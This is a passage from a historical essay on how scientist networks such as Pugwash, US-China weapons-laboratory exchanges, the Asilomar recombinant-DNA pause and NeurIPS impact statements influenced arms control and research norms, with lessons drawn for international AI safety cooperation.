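Pugwash seems to have had more effect in Moscow than in Washington, even though the Soviet Union was the more closed country. Evangelista (1995) offers an explanation in *The paradox of state strength*. A centralised state gives outsiders few points of access, so they can easily fail to reach anyone with influence. But if they persuade the leader, the state can act decisively because few other bodies can block the decision. In a decentralised country like the United States, nearly anyone can find an official or a senator to listen, but so can their opponents.

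The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the space-based missile defence that President Reagan announced in March 1983, comes close to a test of this. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who held Millionshchikov's old post at the Academy, responded by founding a committee of Soviet scientists to make the stability argument back to the Americans. The committee argued in a book that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. According to von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov, the book's direct effect on the American debate was negligible. At home, it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, to rely on countermeasures instead of building a rival system. Gorbachev was also short of money, which gave him another reason to welcome the advice.

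When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, scientists there could campaign much more freely for disarmament but achieved less, because generals, weapons designers and members of parliament could now campaign too. Meanwhile, American members of the same network gained influence, and *The paradox of state strength* gives them a good deal of the credit for President Clinton's change of policy on nuclear testing.

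The paradox concerns what happens after a leader is persuaded, but leaders often aren't persuaded. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Nikita Khrushchev in person that most of the nuclear tests then planned were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

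Scientists could more easily prove their influence when they did something publicly visible. The best example concerns a ban on nuclear testing, which disputes over verification had stalled for decades. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. American weapons laboratories had claimed that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet government would not accept the inspections that the United States wanted.

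In an earlier attempt to solve this, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed on a system of monitoring stations. When diplomats took over that autumn, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the system would need more stations. The Soviet side suspected a trick, because it could not believe that a government would change its position on so important a matter merely because of new findings. The scientists' shared standards for judging evidence were little use once people who did not share them were in charge.

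In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. That autumn, at the physicist Niels Bohr's centenary celebration in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that the Soviet government might let a private group set up seismic monitors on its territory. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, was already proposing something similar. The Soviet foreign ministry turned him down, and he was ready to give up until a colleague suggested trying the Academy of Sciences.

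The Academy liked the idea. In April 1986 von Hippel went to Moscow with a group of parliamentarians, who met the foreign minister but only exchanged polite statements. Von Hippel then took them to see Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. A workshop followed in May, and the Academy and Cochran's organisation agreed to put seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

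The project fits Evangelista's paradox well. The official route failed in Moscow, but one well-connected physicist was then enough to get the project through. Most senior officials in Washington disliked the project, but this made little difference because middle-ranking officials handled the paperwork under ordinary rules. Export licences for sensitive equipment went through rather smoothly, while visas for the Soviet scientists caused trouble.

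Von Hippel thinks that the project probably had more political impact than Gorbachev's halt to testing. He helped organise it, so his view may be biased. But we don't need his account to know that the Soviet government let foreigners install monitoring equipment near one of its most secret sites. It did so before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. The project also produced data that could help in designing a permanent monitoring network. It did not end American testing, and governments did not conclude a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

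### The sceptics

Kraft and Sachse doubt that anyone can measure Pugwash's influence properly. The organisers did delicate business by telephone or in person rather than on paper, and governments still keep many nuclear files secret. It is also unclear what should count as influence. A private remark at a conference might pass through three people and end up in a minister's briefing, and no archive would show where it began. Kraft and Sachse suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. That seems a poor substitute, because an organisation can last for decades on goodwill and habit. But their caution about the archives is well founded, and it applies to both enthusiastic and dismissive claims about Pugwash's influence.

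Famous scientists also failed often. In 1944 Bohr, perhaps the most admired physicist alive after Einstein, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before an arms race began, and suggested that scientists could make the first contacts. Churchill wanted Bohr locked up. The next year a group of scientists on the bomb project, including Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, recommended demonstrating the weapon before using it on a city. The government consulted four other eminent physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, and they replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

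In von Hippel's account, Bohr and Szilard's group were right about the arms race. They had prestige, sound reasoning and at least a hearing, but these weren't enough. The arms controllers of the 1960s also had numbers, time, jobs inside the government and a proposal that leaders could accept without giving up very much.

### The biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is on Millionshchikov's list of successes, was the worst failure. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed and ratified it, then built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines.

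In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, finally admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had continued.

Soviet scientists failed to stop this, and thousands of them worked on it. One of its leading promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who, like Millionshchikov and Velikhov, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Evangelista's paradox applies here too, since a centralised state can act as quickly on one scientist's advice to break a treaty in secret as on another's advice to restrain itself.

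A national missile defence is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. It needs enormous radars and fixed launch sites, which satellites can photograph, while a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. Western scientists could be on excellent terms with their Soviet colleagues and still learn nothing about such a plant, because the colleagues either did not know about it or could not talk about it.

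### What could recur for AI

Maas (2019) used Adler's work to draw lessons for military AI in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* One lesson was that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. Another was that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them. Both are reasonable readings of the nuclear case, but they depend on conditions that AI may not share.

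Some of the conditions for success are within the researchers' control. Kubbig names three that helped Pugwash succeed: a subject raised at the right moment, networks that last, and a strategy built on common interests. AI researchers can set up small groups that meet for years. They can also look for arguments like the one about missile defence, that restraint serves each country's own interest. For example, if a company loses control of a dangerous system, its own country may well be the first to suffer. A government could accept that argument without trusting its rival.

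Access to leaders is harder to predict. Evangelista notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access because the leadership respected them. He leaves open whether scientists in China have the same access, and whether Chinese leaders could follow their advice over the objections of the security establishment. He adds that unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviets were special because they were rare. Chinese and American researchers have had far more contact, which gives them more chances to persuade each other but gives a government less reason to take an interest in any one meeting.

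Other conditions look difficult or impossible to reproduce. Evangelista lists rough nuclear parity and the cost of the arms race to a weaker Soviet economy among the things that favoured cooperation. China's economy is strong, and neither China nor the United States can count the other's AI capabilities the way the United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles. AI also looks more like biology than missile defence in how hard it is to monitor. Underground explosions shake the ground and large radars show up in photographs, but a dangerous AI system could run in an ordinary data centre.

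AI also differs from missile defense in what states would lose by restricting it. In the ABM Treaty, the superpowers gave up a very expensive technology that many of their own experts thought would not work. AI does work, companies sell it, and governments want it for their economies as well as their armies. Giving up some narrow and frightening use of AI might require about as little sacrifice as the ABM Treaty did, but slowing down frontier AI in general would require governments to give up far more than the nuclear scientists ever persuaded them to.

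The arms-control scientists could also make their case with simple arithmetic. American and Soviet physicists who disagreed about how well an interceptor worked could each use their own figure and still see that the other side would build more warheads in response. AI researchers have no equally simple calculation of how a model might escape control or how likely that is, so they have less to show a sceptical colleague from another country.

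## What happened when China joined earlier networks of security scientists?

China was one of the ten countries represented at the first Pugwash conference in 1957, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse record in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018). China had no standing group of arms-control scientists until 1991. Between those years, its physicists built atomic and hydrogen bombs, left Pugwash, came back, and began private talks with Americans who had also built bombs. By 1998 the two countries' weapons laboratories were working together on ways to guard nuclear material. An espionage scandal ended that work the following year.

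### Zhou Peiyuan and Pugwash

The Chinese government was wary of Pugwash before the conferences began. Bertrand Russell and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the manifesto that led to the conferences, thinking they were writing to a colleague. Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about the letters, took the matter as far as the premier's office and drafted replies in Li's name, but Russell never got an answer.

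Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, attended four Pugwash conferences between 1957 and 1960 with the government's approval, according to Gordon Barrett's *Minding the Gap* (2020). In *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), Barrett used Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials chose the participants, shaped their message and set their aims. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and display solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they also saw a possible back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

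Moscow ran its delegations in a similar way, and Soviet delegates still took ideas home. Millwood, reviewing Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, accepts that the Chinese scientists were emissaries of the state but finds that they also took part in real scientific exchange on their trips.

For the next 25 years China took no formal part in Pugwash, and its officials were ambivalent about it or openly hostile. They had reasons to distrust arms control in general. In 1963 the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Zhu Guangya, the chief organiser of the Chinese bomb project, for a report on the new treaty against testing in the atmosphere. Zhu titled his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done almost all the tests they needed and wanted to stop China from doing its own. His suspicion had a basis, since Kennedy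 hoped that the treaty would somehow keep China from becoming a nuclear power, as Wang (2019) notes in *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of the Chinese-American talks.

Personal ties outlasted China's official break with Pugwash. Barrett credits Zhou Peiyuan and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin with a central part in the long effort that formally brought China back in 1985. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, had met Zhou at Pugwash years before and renewed the acquaintance in Beijing in 1974. These friendships made China's later return easier, but there is little sign that they changed Chinese policy in the meantime.

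### The Academy talks

Wolfgang Panofsky, the American who started arms-control talks with China, had first been the Chinese government's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing. He was a former director of Stanford's linear accelerator and chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s. When he proposed similar talks to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it replied that a civilian body was not the right partner.

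In May 1988 Panofsky finally met with about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of the country's hydrogen bomb. The only other American in the room was an undergraduate taking notes. Zhu Guangya, whose consent mattered most, stayed away.

T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate in physics at Columbia University, then arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch. The Chinese Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States in the same small group in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs, but American security rules kept them from learning this. Lee also wrote to a marshal with influence over nuclear policy to vouch for Panofsky. At the lunch Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best.

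Zhu got permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and two days of formal talks followed in October. Hu Side, a weapons designer who took part, recalled much later that the Chinese group reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. Panofsky didn't know about these nightly reports, and when he tried to brief Zhu at the closing banquet, he found him oddly uninterested.

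The talks lapsed after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and resumed in California in October 1991. That year China set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, with Zhu as chairman. He had already enlarged the staff studying arms control at the defence-technology commission where he worked. He also helped make arms-control physics a branch of applied physics, with its own students.

The Chinese community grew out of the bomb programme, and at first its leaders mainly wanted to anticipate foreign political pressure. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, under international pressure, had overruled the weapons scientists and ended testing in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that they should study foreign politics because it could disrupt their work at any time.

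Whether this group was an epistemic community is debatable. All its members were state employees, and most were close to the security system. At the first meeting, Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine quite freely, while none of the Chinese participants directly questioned Chinese policy. But Cross's point about officially convened groups applies here, because some members seem to have developed views that nobody had assigned to them.

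Three people started the talks, which might have ended in May 1988 without Lee. Panofsky stepped down in 1993, but Wang describes the talks as continuing under his successors, with their thirtieth anniversary in 2018. By then each side had an organisation that could replace people as they left. These organisations took a long time to build, even though Zhu's position meant that his support alone could secure most of the access needed, as in Evangelista's paradox.

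### Did China learn or adapt?

In *Learning versus Adaptation*, published in January 1996, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston framed the main question about this period as whether China was learning or adapting. Either process can lead a government to sign the same treaty. A government learns when its officials change their minds about what makes the country secure, and adapts when it keeps its old goals but pursues them differently because circumstances have changed.

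In September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. At first sight, this suggests that China had learned from foreign scientists, because the treaty would freeze a large Chinese disadvantage in testing. Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) gives the totals as 45 or 46 tests for China, 715 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes.

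But the Chinese scientists had seen the ban coming. Wang describes how they persuaded their government to speed up underground testing in 1986, and again in 1992 when the United States proposed a comprehensive ban. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced within hours that it would stop. These tests helped it develop smaller, lighter warheads. One took place in October 1994 while Hecker, unaware of it, was visiting the laboratory responsible.

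This is good evidence of adaptation. China gave up testing after finishing the tests it most wanted, as Zhu had accused the superpowers of doing in 1963. Contact with foreign arms controllers may even have helped the weapons programme by giving it warning, although the first acceleration came two years before Panofsky's seminar.

Most of the evidence of learning is about individuals. In 1991 Zhu told the Americans that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated". The next year he co-wrote a paper arguing that a new weapon usually starts another round of the arms race, and that countermeasures can make the weapon pointless. American scientists had made the same case against missile defence. These are striking views from a man who had spent his career on the bomb. However, his 1991 remarks were close to China's long-standing official pledge never to use nuclear weapons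 first, so he would not have had to change his mind much to make them.

A narrower dispute, over China's demand for a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, is a better test of the talks' influence. Panofsky's committee argued against such explosions, citing American and Soviet failures, and China had dropped the demand by the time it signed the test ban. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had resisted the argument, also changed his mind, but he said this was because of the radioactive pollution and had nothing to do with Panofsky. Panofsky believed the talks had probably helped. The Chinese archives that might settle the matter are largely closed.

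Richard Garwin, the longest-serving member of the American committee, went further and listed China's signature on the test ban among the achievements of the talks. His claim is hard to accept as it stands, because American diplomatic pressure and the wish to avoid isolation could also explain the signature, and no account based on persuasion explains why China sped up its testing before it signed. Most likely, some of the scientists changed their thinking while the government mainly adapted to its circumstances. The talks did leave China with trained specialists who had a professional interest in arms control, whom it had lacked in 1985.

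### What the weapons laboratories exchanged

Contact between the weapons laboratories also began with a friendship. In 1964 Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen as Ray Nix, an American who later joined Los Alamos. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years bringing its staff together with Chinese weapons scientists. Few people, even in China, knew how close he was to the country's weapons programme.

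In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site, where no Westerner had been before. Agnew took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them with links to US intelligence. The Americans were also collecting secrets on these visits, with their hosts' permission. According to a history published by AFSA, the association of American diplomats, what visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

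The State Department approved a formal exchange in July 1994. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and then move on to warhead safety. But officials limited the exchange to arms control and the protection of nuclear material, and six government bodies supervised it. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, describes the arrangement from the inside in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. No money went to China, and each side contributed equipment and work.

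The main project was a demonstration, held near Beijing in June 1998, of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the vault, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists had travelled 28 hours to attend an earlier workshop, where American scientists explained how they helped their government control nuclear exports. After the workshop, a representative of the Chinese laboratory said that the laboratory needed a similar role at home: "the government has to listen to us."

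Both sides also refused some exchanges. The US Department of Energy would not let Chinese visitors see the Nevada test site, although Americans had visited China's test site at Lop Nur. Two Chinese institutes turned down a joint study of seismic signals from mining, one of them because the data might reveal the size of past Chinese tests.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information about six other warheads.

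The Cox Committee's classified report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use elements of it in its next generation of missiles. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they had him held in solitary confinement for moving restricted files to an insecure computer. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling them, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker is critical of the investigation but still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

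Among the committee's critics, scholars at Stanford objected that it made sweeping claims without enough evidence for readers to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from published work. They also found factual errors.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its programme. But the panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. It found no sign that the theft had yet improved China's deployed weapons. It also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation.

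The case against the exchange was much weaker than the case that China had spied. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply to the committee, rejects the committee's suggestion that the scientists had met without controls, and describes elaborate controls that applied from the start. The exchange also held its first workshops in 1996, after the informant had come forward in 1995. Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, so the dates do not rule out a leak through earlier contacts, but nobody has shown publicly that any of these visits was the source.

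The exchange ended anyway. American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. Hecker tried to revive the work in 2004. Hu Side was willing, but the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The American official responsible could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

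The general had personal reasons to insist. Many people in China also believed the Cox Report and took it to mean that their celebrated weapons pioneers had copied American work. Some of the pioneers found that even their relatives believed this. The scandal damaged the participants' reputations in both countries. As of July 2026, the exchange had not resumed.

Contacts outside the weapons laboratories did much better. The Academy talks continued, as did meetings organised by Stanford. Hecker joined Stanford's faculty in 2005 and spent much of the next two decades discussing nuclear terrorism and North Korea with Chinese weapons scientists he already knew. These meetings could not replace the regular access to China's weapons complex that the United States had lost. The break did not isolate China, whose weapons laboratory had been working with its Russian counterparts since the early 1990s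 and continued to do so.

AI researchers could face the same danger. The Cox Committee began by investigating rockets, and the theft that made headlines probably had nothing to do with the work on alarms and vaults. A spying case at a company could end a well-run exchange on AI safety even if the company had no part in it. The exchange would have a better chance of surviving if some of the contact took place in universities and academies, away from the organisations with the most valuable secrets.

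### Nuclear power and civil aviation

China's record in civilian industry is more encouraging. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told AI2050, which funds AI research, that he had started from a puzzle: China has a remarkably good safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation, even though many people expect an authoritarian country with fast-growing industries to have bad accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration held up China as a model when it was helping India to make flying safer.

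In early findings, Ding attributes much of the improvement in safety to international industry associations. A crash or a meltdown hurts the reputation of every airline or reactor operator, so the strong firms have a reason to help the weak ones. Companies share records of accidents and near misses privately with their peers, who can press them to improve. Ding thinks a badly run nuclear plant will submit its figures if only its peers will see them, but may well refuse if the public will too. The findings come from interviews about organisations that disclose very little, and the firms may give a flattering account of why they improved.

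China also adapted the safety practices it borrowed. American aviation relies on pilots and technicians to report mistakes, and protects them when they do. Chinese staff feared punishment for reporting, so the authorities punished people who failed to report. Both countries ended up with rigorous reporting, which suggests that a country can adopt another's safety norm without adopting its way of enforcing it.

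Governments helped as well. From 1984 the US Energy Department trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods that keep nuclear material from going missing. By 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker says that these few specialists formed the foundation of China's safeguards system, which they first applied at the country's two nuclear power plants. American and Chinese nuclear regulators kept working together even after the Cox Report.

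Governments were far less willing to share safety techniques closely tied to weapons. During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, his hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without authority. Although Americans had an obvious interest in Chinese warheads being hard to misuse, the Energy Department refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

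In AI safety, sharing a procedure for reporting incidents reveals little about how to build a better model, but sharing a test for whether a model can design a weapon may reveal a good deal. Judging by the nuclear record, governments should find the reporting procedure much easier to share. Companies may still need prompting. Reactor operators formed their worldwide association only after Chernobyl, and Ding pointed out that there had not yet been an AI accident on that scale.

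## Can a scientific profession hold its own members to a safety norm?

Researchers depend on one another for publication, jobs and reputation, so they can punish a colleague who breaks a norm without going to court. In 1974 a handful of biologists got scientists around the world to stop certain experiments just by asking. In 2018, however, a Chinese biologist announced that he had edited the genes of two babies, ignoring a well-known norm. Machine-learning researchers have so far tried milder measures, mostly questionnaires and pledges.

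### What colleagues can withhold

Journals and conferences can refuse a paper, or make its authors answer questions about possible harm before it appears. Peer reviewers, the fellow researchers who judge submissions, apply these rules. But they see a paper only after the work is done, and a group that chooses not to publish avoids review.

Funders can act earlier, by attaching safety conditions to a grant and stopping payment if the researcher breaks them. This is probably the strongest means a profession has of enforcing a norm, but the profession only partly controls it, because the biggest funders of science are usually government agencies. It also doesn't constrain anyone with private money.

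Departments can decline to hire someone who has broken a norm, and colleagues can stop inviting them to conferences or writing papers with them. These sanctions work best in a small field where people know what their colleagues are doing. They work less well across borders, because a researcher shunned abroad may still have a good career at home.

Researchers can also refuse to do the work, as the signatories of the KAIST boycott threatened to do. A refusal can stop a project before it starts, but only if the people refusing are hard to replace.

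Apart from refusal, all of these depend on somebody finding out what a colleague is doing.

### The pause of 1974

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor about her next experiment. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that her instructor was horrified and contacted Berg. Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later, other researchers in California showed that bacteria could copy animal genes, and the worry spread.

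The technique produced recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists feared they might create new infectious agents whose behaviour nobody could predict. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert genes from animal viruses into DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international conference.

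Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the same. Since there were no inspections, this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, a serious breach would have been hard to hide from colleagues waiting to do the same work, because the pause lasted just seven months and covered a short list of experiments in a young field.

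About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States, and more than a tenth were journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of safeguards. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

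Some experiments remained off limits, including any that used genes from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins, and any that grew more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Both a researcher and a rival working nearby could usually tell whether a planned experiment was on this list.

The participants could not enforce their proposals. They urged individual scientists to follow them until countries wrote their own codes. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, and that institutions then had to comply or lose their NIH funding. Private companies complied voluntarily. The profession had therefore relied on goodwill for about two years before a government funder began enforcing rules.

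### Money, rivals and a broken rule

The first well-known breach came within a year of the guidelines. Early in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin. One of them used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, that the NIH had not yet certified. He apparently thought it had. The group learned of the mistake on 4 February but, by Yi's account, kept working with the results for about a month before destroying them. The university investigated only because of a rumour, which came too late to stop the breach.

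Commercial interest was also present during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Stanford later said it would require companies licensing the patent to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that patenting controlled how anyone used the technology.

Some European scientists suspected that the pause was meant to protect the Americans' lead. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague describe it as a "closed shop": the Americans had got their first results and were now telling everyone else to wait. Yet the Europeans cooperated. Their professional association, the European Molecular Biology Organization, helped pay for the conference and sent delegates, and one of its members helped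 to organise it. In 1976 its advisory committee proposed that Western Europe adopt the NIH guidelines. The committee wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that nobody would be at a disadvantage, and it later helped get those rules relaxed. Chinese AI researchers would have at least as much reason for suspicion if Americans proposed a pause while ahead. The European response suggests that they would be more likely to accept one if they had helped to write it.

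The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Berg reports hundreds of millions of experiments over the next thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. But this was not obvious in 1974, and biologists gave up little by pausing.

The Asilomar conference also left out the hardest subjects. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses, at a time when the Soviet biological weapons programme was growing.

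Berg doubts the same approach would work on most later disputes. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had taken a fixed position, and they wanted the research to continue. Berg thinks a conference would end in acrimony if economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement were involved.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Engineering humans became a practical question again around 2015, after a new tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit genes. Scientists worried most about germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change to its own children.

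There was already a norm against using gene editing to make babies. Since 2003, Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden fertility clinics to manipulate the genes of human embryos for reproduction. In March 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg and Baltimore urged colleagues not to attempt it. *Trust in Science* compares their call for a voluntary ban with Asilomar. That December the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington with the American and British academies. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The limits of the norm were unclear, though. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

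He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and had trained in the United States. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. In late November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, journalists uncovered the project, and He Jiankui announced in online videos that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019.

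Chinese scientists condemned the experiment at least as fast as foreigners did. Within about a day, more than a hundred of them had signed a statement in which they called it crazy and a blow to the reputation of Chinese science. He Jiankui's university said it had known nothing, and dismissed him in January. The summit's organisers called the work irresponsible and contrary to international norms, and its chair, Baltimore, called it "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He Jiankui went to Hong Kong to defend the experiment, so he evidently felt he owed an explanation. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the norm existed and scientists in China and the West shared it.

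The norm still didn't prevent the births. Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's plan beforehand, and some advised against it, but none raised the alarm in public. There was also no obvious body to tell. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, provincial investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. Peer review could not help either, because he had not published anything about the births when the news broke.

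The punishment came from the state. The 2003 rules carried no criminal penalty for editing an embryo, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000. The Chinese legislature then addressed the lack of a criminal penalty. A new civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect ethics. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since that March, makes implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime in serious cases, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

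The scientific profession has not fully excluded He Jiankui. He returned to research after leaving prison in 2022, and a private university in Wuhan hired him the following year.

In the recombinant-DNA case, scientists wrote the norm and the NIH supplied the penalty for breaking it. Here, an international network of scientists had stated the norm, but a Chinese court imposed the penalty. The profession made it easier for the Chinese government to act, since nobody of any standing in China was defending the experiment. A state would probably be less willing to punish someone for breaking an AI safety norm if it wanted the forbidden system for itself.

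### The impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and publishing there helps a researcher's career a good deal. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Authors could write that this was not applicable, and reviewers could not reject a paper over its statement alone.

Most authors complied, but their statements were short. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 papers and found that about 10 percent had opted out. The average statement was 169 words. Words for positive effects were more common than words for negative ones, though this is a crude measure. In an earlier survey, just under half of the authors who replied had spent less than an hour on the task. Some took it seriously, and 16 percent of those surveyed had asked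 for outside help.

Opt-out rates were similar across continents, at 9 percent in North America, 12 percent in Europe and 11 percent in Asia. Statements were shorter in papers whose authors all worked in China (135 words) than in those whose authors all worked in the United States (182 words). Ashurst and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including different attitudes to ethics and the requirement to write in English. So a conference can get researchers in rival countries to follow the same rule, at least on paper, though this rule only required them to write a paragraph.

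A separate ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag worrying papers, and the organisers sent 13 technically strong ones to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that four of these were rejected and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility. According to the template in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI exercise coaching, submissions without the checklist face rejection without review, but authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a short justification. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, met this requirement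 by answering "No" on societal impacts, with the justification that it discussed one benefit and no harms.

NeurIPS (2026) also states in its current handbook that it does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The words "primary goal" make the rule narrow. It would allow a better method for tracking moving objects from the air, whatever armies later did with it. The possible penalties for breaking the code of ethics are serious and include withdrawing a published paper and informing the author's employer. But in its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says that it rejects papers on ethical grounds only rarely, for gross violations.

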